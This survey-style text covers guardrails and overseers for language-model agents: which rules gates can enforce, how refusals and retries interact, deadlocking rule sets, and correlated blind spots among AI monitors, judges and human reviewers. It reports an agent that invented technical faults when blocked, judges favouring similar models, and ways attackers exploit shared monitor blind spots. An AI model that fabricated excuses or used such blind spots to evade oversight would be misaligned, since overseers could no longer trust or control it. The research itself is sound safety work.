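Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks which rules a guardrail can enforce when actions carry unlimited data, such as names and amounts. The guardrail, which Ray calls a gate, judges each proposed action before it happens. It can store data, keep counts and consult certain yes-or-no facts, which the theorem assumes to be correct. It has to stop every violation without ever interfering with a history that obeys the rule. Ray proves that such a gate exists for a rule that allows at least one history if and only if

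- every violation becomes irreparable after finitely many actions, so that no continuation could satisfy the rule, and
- a machine with the same kinds of memory and facts can recognise the histories that have not yet reached this point.

Rules that meet the first condition are called safety rules. The condition is necessary because the gate cannot enforce a rule that forbids some infinite history if the agent could still satisfy the rule after any finite part of that history. The gate would have to allow each action in turn, since the history so far may still turn out to be acceptable, and so it would allow the whole forbidden history. When both conditions hold, the gate can run the recognising machine and block any action the machine would reject.

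Ray's example of an unenforceable rule is that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. If the gate blocks a payment, it may stop an agent that would have confirmed it, but if the gate allows the payment, it cannot undo it should the confirmation never come. Several gates with vetoes would have the same limit, since together they act as one gate. The theorem has no controllability condition because the gate can block any action.

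Ray's other main result is about checking in advance whether a set of rules would ever forbid anything. No algorithm can always decide this if the rules may use two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, because two such counters can simulate any computer. An algorithm can decide it with polynomial memory if counters only go up and each test compares one counter with a fixed limit. A counter's exact value no longer matters once it has passed every limit, and if each recipient has a separate counter, analysing one recipient is enough. Spending caps and a ban on sending after the user withdraws permission both meet these restrictions.

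The class also allows several monitors to run side by side, each able to reject an action. But Ray's test determines only whether the monitors ever forbid something, not whether they leave the agent a way to finish. The rule that deployments must not outnumber approvals falls outside the class, because the number of unused approvals can fall. This alone does not make the rule undecidable, and Gu and Zhu can analyse it because they assume finitely many reachable states.

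### What happens after a refusal

In supervisory control theory, a vetoed event doesn't happen, and nothing else changes. A language-model agent whose action is vetoed usually receives an error message and may then retry the action, try something else or give up. Gu and Zhu model this as a loop in which the agent keeps proposing actions until the supervisor accepts one. Each proposal requires one inference call, which is one run of the language model. They call a supervisor intrusive if it leads to many refusals or inference calls.

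In this loop, the most permissive safe supervisor can be much more intrusive than a stricter one. In Gu and Zhu's example, an agent can reach a goal directly or through a room where it may propose a forbidden action. Suppose the agent proposes each route half the time. Once in the room, it proposes the forbidden action 99 percent of the time, perhaps because of an injected instruction, and otherwise proposes to leave for the goal.

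- The most permissive supervisor lets the agent enter, because the room itself is safe. The agent needs one call to choose a route and, if it enters the room, an average of 100 more to leave. The expected total is 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 51 calls.
- A stricter supervisor never lets the agent enter. The agent needs two calls on average before it proposes the direct route.

The ratio between the two totals grows without bound as the forbidden proposal becomes more likely. If the agent is limited to ten calls, it would fail to reach the goal about 46 percent of the time under the permissive supervisor and 0.1 percent under the strict one.

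Gu and Zhu show how to compute the least intrusive supervisor from estimates of what the agent will propose. The supervisor refuses an otherwise safe action when accepting it has a higher expected cost than refusing it and waiting for another proposal. Wrong estimates can't make it unsafe, because it only adds vetoes to a safe supervisor, but they can make it wasteful. If the agent in fact proposed the room 99 percent of the time and almost always left at once, the strict supervisor would need 100 calls on average, while the permissive one would need only two.

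For the release agent, the method can determine the order of the two checks. Suppose an injected instruction can make the agent ask for an early deployment when the tests have run but the scan hasn't. If the agent asks more than about 72 percent of the time in that situation, the least intrusive supervisor prevents the situation by requiring the scan first. At 90 percent, requiring the scan first reduces the extra refusals from about 4.4 per run to 1.2.

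These results assume that the agent's probabilities depend only on the current state, whereas a real agent may learn from a refusal or keep repeating itself. They still raise a problem under the conjunctive rule, because one overseer's permissive default can lead an agent that retries into a situation where another overseer has to refuse it repeatedly.

Blocking an action can also change what the agent attempts next. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically unless someone intervenes. After a block, one stops safely and the other attempts a new violation, so no amount of data from unsupervised runs could distinguish them. Ray also ran an agent on the same 389 tasks with and without a guardrail. The guardrail prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when it was present. A more lenient guardrail prevented 29 attacks, while 22 others succeeded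 only when it was present. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

Agents often recover from refusals. In simulations by Kekatos and colleagues, four out of five runs with a refusal still reached an outcome that obeyed the rules. Yu and colleagues tested an agent on airline customer service, where their guardrail blocked 226 attempts to change data and allowed 116. The chance of completing a task in both of two attempts rose from 27 to 41 percent, because many of the blocked changes would have made the task fail. Recovery takes time. In an email experiment by Palumbo and colleagues, FORGE increased running time by 35 to 104 percent, partly because agents tried again after a refusal.

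### Filters that affect one another

Under the conjunctive rule, the order in which overseers judge an action makes no difference. Sistla and colleagues use the proof assistant Lean to prove this for Tether's rules. They also prove that a denial overrides any approval and that a denied action leaves the recorded state unchanged.

The order of filters can matter when one of them alters an action. Suppose one filter removes account numbers from outgoing messages and another blocks any message that contains one. A message with an account number goes out if the removal filter runs first, but is blocked if the other does. Ray proves that letting a gate substitute a safer action doesn't increase the range of rules it can enforce, although it can make blocking less disruptive. Each filter must also check the final version of the action, because a later filter may change something an earlier one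 approved.

Overseers can also interfere with each other through their records. If overseer 1 uses up an approval when it accepts a payment, and overseer 2 then vetoes the payment, the approval is lost even though the payment was never made. The theory avoids this because supervisors update their state only when an event occurs. Kekatos and colleagues achieve the same effect by testing each call on a copy of the recorded state and keeping the changes only if the combined verdict allows the call. Gu and Zhu also require the software to process actions one at a time, so that nothing changes between the check and the action.

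### Checking for contradictory rules

Supervisory control theory usually assumes fixed rules, but developers often revise guardrails that are already in use. In VEPA, a language model proposes new rules in response to mistakes. A conventional program accepts a rule only if it is valid and free of conflict, and the rule takes effect only once enough evidence supports it.

Nguyen and colleagues use "conflict" in a different sense, in which two rules conflict if one allows an event that the other refuses. In supervisory control, such a disagreement is normal, and the veto wins. Two rules that only refuse events can never conflict by VEPA's definition, even if together they make a task impossible, so the two reviewers who each waited for the other's step would pass the check.

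Other systems check different things:

| Source | What the check looks for | How far it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | one rule allows what another refuses | one event |
| Palumbo and colleagues | contradictory or redundant rules | one action and its recorded history |
| Yu and colleagues | a rule that blocks the tool needed to satisfy it | one rule and the available tools |
| Gu and Zhu | states from which the agent can't finish | every reachable state, with one supervisor |

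Yu and colleagues also describe a tool by Mondl and others that translates instructions into Cedar, a language for access rules. It uses Cedar's analyser to check for conflicting rules and rules that have no effect. Sistla and colleagues describe Cedar as stateless, meaning it evaluates each request without a record of earlier ones. Analysing such rules alone can't show that one permitted action will make a later one impossible.

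NOMOS comes closest to a practical test for blocking. It uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules and then checks them with ordinary code. In one case, the policy required the agent to identify the customer before anything else. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the customer had been identified, including the tools that identify customers. NOMOS repairs such a rule by exempting those tools. It found structural faults in 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop.

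However, this check applies to each rule separately. Yu and colleagues report that two rules can both pass and still cause a deadlock if each blocks the tool needed to satisfy the other. They built such a pair, and NOMOS loaded it without a warning. A search for cycles among rules and the tools that satisfy them would flag this pair, much as Goorden and colleagues' graph flags possible conflicts between components.

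NOMOS also replays its rules on recordings of an unsupervised agent. For a telephone company's policy, the replay exposed a rule that would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. The rule was structurally sound but reversed the policy's meaning. The replay can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, so it can miss blockages that the agent would reach only by then acting differently.

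As described, none of the checks by Nguyen, Palumbo or Yu and their colleagues tests whether several rules together always leave the agent a way to finish its task. Gu and Zhu's method tests this for a single supervisor, but they leave partial views and the analysis of large models in parts to future work. If a rule changes during a task, the agent may already be in a state that was safe under the old rules but has no way to finish under the new ones. A test that starts only from the initial state would miss this problem.

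### Agents with no permitted way to finish

In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) studied what an agent does when it can't satisfy all its instructions. They used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as a bank's customer service agent. It had to help customers with their bills, but a controller prevented it from opening the billing records. A second language model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers then removed the agent's honest ways of getting out of this conflict one by one, for example by forbidding it to step out of its role.

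While the agent still had honest options, it invented no excuses in 360 turns of conversation. It sometimes revealed information from its instructions, dropped its role or referred the customer elsewhere. Under stronger restrictions, it invented technical faults and presented them as facts. This happened in six of eight long conversations, although one of the six contained only one such turn and another only five. In a few single trials, giving the agent the correct information stopped the inventions only if the agent received it early enough.

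This evidence is limited to one model and a small number of conversations. The added instructions also allowed the model to give plausible explanations and hinted at this kind of behaviour, so the inventions were not entirely spontaneous. Even so, the study shows how a blocked agent can differ from a blocked machine. The agent can usually still write messages when all its tool calls are blocked, so the result is closer to a livelock than a deadlock.

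Designers can avoid this by always letting the agent stop and hand the task to a person. If a handover counts as finished and no overseer can veto it, the overseers can't block the system in the formal sense. But the nonblocking test then no longer shows whether the agent can do its job. In Gu and Zhu's one-phase release design, a safe and nonblocking supervisor exists if it may also prevent the reviewer from approving a change, but every run that finishes under it ends with the agent abandoning the release. Designers therefore need to run the test twice, once counting a handover as finished and once counting only completed tasks.

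## Overseers that make mistakes, separately and together

The classical theory allows for overseers who see little but assumes they never misjudge what they see. Guardrails and human reviewers do misjudge, causing both false blocks and misses. Adding overseers changes both error rates, and by how much depends heavily on whether the overseers make the same mistakes.

### Five overseers with a veto each

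Suppose five overseers each block 2 percent of good actions and miss 10 percent of harmful ones, and their errors are independent. Under the conjunctive rule, a good action goes ahead only if all five allow it, so the chance of a false block is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

A task of 20 good actions needs 100 correct approvals, so the chance of at least one interruption is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent, compared with 33 percent for a single overseer. But a harmful action gets through only if all five overseers miss it, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

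Ray gives bounds on the combined error rates of overseers that each have a veto, and these hold however the overseers' errors overlap. With the error rates above, the five together falsely block between 2 and 10 percent of good actions and miss between 0 and 10 percent of harmful ones. If their errors are independent, false blocks are close to the maximum and misses are close to the minimum. More overlap tends to produce fewer false blocks and more misses.

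Now suppose that all five share a blind spot that covers 5 percent of harmful actions, perhaps a kind of attack that none of them recognises. To keep each overseer's total miss rate at 10 percent, let each one miss 1 in 19 of the remaining harmful actions, independently of the others. The five together then miss

0.05 + 0.95 × (1/19)⁵ ≈ 5.00004%.

Two overseers would miss 5.26 percent. Adding the other three prevents only about a quarter of a percentage point of misses and raises false blocks from 4.0 to 9.6 percent. Adding more overseers with the same blind spot cannot bring misses below 5 percent. A k-reliable group still works if a fixed number of its members fail, but a shared blind spot makes all of them fail at once.

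The blind spot matters more if the agent keeps trying. If each harmful attempt succeeds with probability β, independently of the others, at least one of H attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − β)^H. For 20 attempts, that probability is about 0.02 percent with five independent overseers and 64 percent with the shared blind spot. An attacker who looks for the blind spot may need far fewer attempts.

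### Majority votes and single approvals

Other fusion rules balance the two kinds of error differently. Under the disjunctive rule, for example, one approval is enough to allow an action. Under a two-of-three rule, the system stops an action if at least two of three overseers vote to block it. The table uses the same individual error rates as before and assumes that false blocks are independent.

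| Arrangement | False blocks | 20-action tasks interrupted | Misses if independent | Misses with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one overseer | 2% | 33% | 10% | 10% |
| three, conjunctive | 5.9% | 70% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| three, two-of-three | 0.12% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| three, disjunctive | 0.0008% | 0.02% | 27% | 19% |

If errors are independent, the conjunctive rule has a far lower miss rate than the two-of-three rule. With the shared blind spot, their miss rates differ by less than one percentage point, but the conjunctive rule still causes about 50 times as many false blocks. Shared errors therefore weaken the case for giving every overseer a veto.

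However, a majority vote suits only overseers who can all judge the same actions. Under rule B in the send example, only overseer 1 can justify a veto after *read* alone. If stopping the *send* required two votes, the agent could leak the file even though one overseer had correctly objected.

The disjunctive rule is also in use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage filter for the company's coding agent. The first stage is a quick check that errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same input more carefully, and the filter blocks the action only if both stages flag it. Adding the second stage reduced false blocks from 8.5 to 0.4 percent on 10,000 tool calls by employees. On 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, misses rose from 6.6 to 17 percent. The miss rates are imprecise because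 the sample is small, but both changes are in the direction expected from the arithmetic.

### How often AI overseers miss the same actions

The most direct evidence comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested five overseers on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which they should have blocked. One overseer was a layer of 174 fixed rules that search the text of an action for patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges.

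Two of the judges each missed 10.5 percent of the harmful actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1 percent of the actions, but both missed 5.2 percent, almost the same as two overseers in the blind-spot example. The rule layer alone missed 13.4 percent. The rule layer and one of these judges both missed 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent that independence predicts.

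Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers,

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. Two overseers with independent errors give n = 2. For the two judges, n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. Across all pairs, two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.6 layers and the rule layer with one judge 1.8 to 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference where the records showed which model had answered.

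An overseer's own miss rate poorly predicted how much it added to a team. Yang gave the rule layer extra rules for cloud services, which cut its miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent when referrals to a human count as misses. But the extra rules caught nothing that any team of three judges had let through. In the same test, across the four possible teams of three judges, adding the original rule layer caught a total of 86 actions that the teams had missed, while adding the fourth judge caught 22.

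The rule layer missed 53 percent of actions from areas that its rules did not cover well, so even if its errors were independent of the judges', it would let through about half of what a judge missed there. The data were too few to establish that independence. No attacker adapted to the overseers either, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

Larger panels show the same pattern. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of independent votes is

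k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the panel has 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges of this kind could not raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, a measured shared blind spot of 5.1 percent, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of the items were ambiguous enough that people disagreed about them too. Human panels had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on Kohli's three datasets, so the models shared more of their errors than people did.

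Correlations between pairs can also understate the risk that all overseers fail together. Suppose three overseers each miss 10 percent of harmful actions, and every pair misses 1 percent together, as independence predicts. All three could still miss between 0 and 1 percent together, while full independence predicts 0.1 percent. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often all models fail on the same question. This rate limits every method of choosing among their answers. Pairwise correlations understated it by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on open-ended problems, but on multiple-choice questions at least one model was nearly always right.

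### Voting, accuracy and similarity

A majority vote cannot correct an error that most of the voters share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Their majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote often failed to select it. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

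Giving weak models an equal vote can't by itself explain the shortfall, because a majority vote of 15 models with these accuracies would have been right about 98 percent of the time if their errors had been independent. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it is a reasonable choice when nobody knows which model is best. Some of the hardest questions concerned a document that the models had not received or a ruling later than their training data. Adding voters that lack the same information would not help with these questions.

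*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on a much larger scale. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

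These figures need care when applied to vetoes, because they measure how often two models make the same error when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. The second quantity matters more for a veto, since an overseer that can only allow or block has just one way to miss a harmful action. The agreement on wrong answers is still evidence that the errors have common causes.

Accuracy can improve even as errors become more alike. If two overseers have miss rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, their joint miss rate is

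p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two overseers each miss 20 percent, with ρ = 0.25, they both miss 8 percent. If newer models each miss 5 percent, with ρ = 0.5, they both miss 2.6 percent, but the second overseer catches 48 percent of what the first one misses, down from 60 percent. Better models may therefore make the whole system safer even though each additional overseer is less useful.

An overseer may also share errors with the agent it supervises. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge other models' answers without access to the correct solutions. They measured similarity by how much more two models' answers agree than their accuracies predict, including when both give the same wrong answer. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. The relationship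 was weaker but remained after they controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged.

Goel and colleagues found that a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged 71 percent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. An overseer from the same family as the agent may therefore be most lenient where the agent is most likely to be wrong.

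### Detecting a shared error

Overseers that share an error do not disagree about it, so comparing their judgments cannot reveal it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of this for judges that give numerical scores. Suppose every judge scores a certain kind of answer two points too high. The scores would be the same if those answers really were two points better and the judges had no shared error. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a correct solution to compare with, or a strong assumption about the judges.

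Averaging has a related limit. If each of J judges has error variance σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of their mean error is

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

As the number of judges J grows, the independent part of the error variance shrinks toward zero, but the shared part, σ²ρ, remains. An agent can exploit this shared error by trying many answers and keeping the one with the highest average score. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges.

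Even so, a panel can help. In another test, a small model produced up to 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and judges picked one answer per problem. Five judges together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, and they overrated the chosen answers less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat the plain average at picking correct answers. The test is narrow because only 3 percent of the model's answers were correct.

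*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, November 2026) proposes a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An auditor presents two overseers with the same two opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both overseers accept both claims, they must share an error. They therefore accept the same falsehood at least as often as this happens.

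The minimum can be far below the true rate. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the test could certify a minimum of only 2 to 11 percent. The test misses cases where both overseers accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. A similar test for guardrails could have them judge whether each of two contradictory descriptions of an action is accurate, but it would also miss consistent errors.

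### The limit set by information

Combining verdicts cannot make up for information that none of the overseers has. Ray proves a precise version of this for a single proposed action. Let I be everything the overseers can observe before the action, and suppose their decisions do not affect I. For each miss rate β, let B(β) be the lowest false-block rate that any rule using only I can achieve while missing at most a fraction β of harmful actions. An ensemble of overseers that uses only I and misses at most that fraction cannot have a false-block rate below B(β).

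This holds because the overseers' combined verdict is itself a rule that uses only I, so the definition of B already includes it. The best rule comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. The rule divides the likelihood of the observed information under a harmful action by its likelihood under a good one, and blocks the action if the ratio is above a threshold. If the ratio equals the threshold, the rule may have to decide at random.

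The send example shows how this works. Suppose that when the agent proposes a *send*, *read* and *connect* have each happened with probability ½, independently. Rule A forbids the *send* only if both have happened. Overseer 1 knows only about *read*. If it blocks a fraction p of the sends that follow a *read*, it misses a fraction 1 − p of the forbidden sends and blocks p/3 of the allowed ones. Blocking sends with no *read* would only add false blocks, so

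B(β) = (1 − β)/3.

Overseer 1 must block a third of the good sends to catch every bad one. A hundred copies of overseer 1 could do no better under any fusion rule. Both error rates can fall to zero if overseer 2's information is used as well.

The theorem limits the best possible rule, but real overseers usually fall short of that rule, so a second overseer that reads the same text can still help by using it differently. Yang's rule layer and judges read almost the same text, but the rule layer's pattern matching caught many of the actions that the judges had misjudged.

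More information can lower B, but only if the overseer can use it. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, one call followed an instruction from the user and the other followed an instruction from a tool's output, where an attacker might have planted it. A judge that saw only the action could do no better than chance at telling them apart. When the judges also saw the source of the instruction, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised call as riskier in 97 percent of pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in 56 percent, and one with half a billion stayed at 50 percent.

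A monitor can also read the model's internal activity, where it might notice an intention that does not appear in the model's action or written reasoning.

Overseers that read internal activity can still make correlated errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, comparing the models' written answers with probes, which are simple classifiers that judge a claim from a model's internal activity. Both written answers in a pair accepted the same false claim 13.3 percent of the time, while both probes in a pair did so 9.1 percent of the time. Nearly all of this improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers (0.28 versus 0.25).

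Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but barely changed how often both accepted a false claim. These experiments compare a pair of probes with a pair of written answers. A layered system would more likely combine a monitor of internal activity with one that reads actions, and their errors could overlap less.

### Human reviewers

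A human reviewer who misses most harmful actions may add little to an AI monitor, even if the two have very different blind spots. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably safe. But users reject 39 percent of the agent's proposed plans, so they seem to examine plans much more closely than permission requests.

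To measure misses directly, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. An AI classifier judged the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
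| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 percent. If each had held a veto, both would have missed 110 commands, only 6 fewer than the classifier missed alone. Independent errors would have given about 100 joint misses, so their errors overlapped only a little more than chance would predict, and the testers' veto would have added little because they would rarely have used it.

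Fatigue made this worse. Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, and testers with nothing of their own at stake may have been less careful than developers working on their own code. Even so, people designing a review process that requires dozens of approvals a day cannot assume that reviewers will make the fiftieth decision as carefully as the first.

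These results also affect how to count referrals to a human. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions for review. Its miss rate is 1.4 percent if referrals count as catches and 9.8 percent if they count as misses. If the reviewers were as inattentive as the testers, the miss rate would be about 8.7 percent, so most of the apparent benefit of referral would disappear.

A reviewer's position also affects which mistakes it can correct. In auto mode, the agent may ask the user for permission after the classifier has blocked an action. The user can then correct a false block, but never sees the actions that the classifier wrongly allowed, and so is not an additional overseer for them.

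The experiment did not test how seeing the classifier's verdict first would have affected the testers. A simple calculation shows why the order could matter. Suppose an AI monitor and a careful reviewer each miss 10 percent of harmful actions, and would miss 1 percent together if they judged independently. If the reviewer sees the monitor's approval first and follows it without checking half the time, joint misses rise to

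0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 5.5%.

The reviewer in effect now shares half of the monitor's blind spot. Hiding the monitor's verdict until the reviewer has decided would avoid this, but the reviewer would have to examine every action from scratch, which could increase fatigue.

### A two-person check in law

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act sets a conjunctive rule for human reviewers of remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Either reviewer can therefore prevent the action by declining to confirm it.

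The requirement has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law may treat the two-person check as disproportionate. The requirement also does not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for this category of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date covers the sections of the Act that include Article 14, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

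Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10 percent of false matches and wrongly rejects 2 percent of true ones. If their errors are independent, the pair confirms 1 percent of false matches and rejects about 4 percent of true ones. However, independence is doubtful even if the reviewers never speak to each other. The system selects people who resemble the person it is looking for, so the false matches that reach the reviewers are likely to be hard to spot, and one that fools the first reviewer may well fool the second. Verifying separately keeps one reviewer from copying the other, but both may still rely on the system because they know it has already reported a match.
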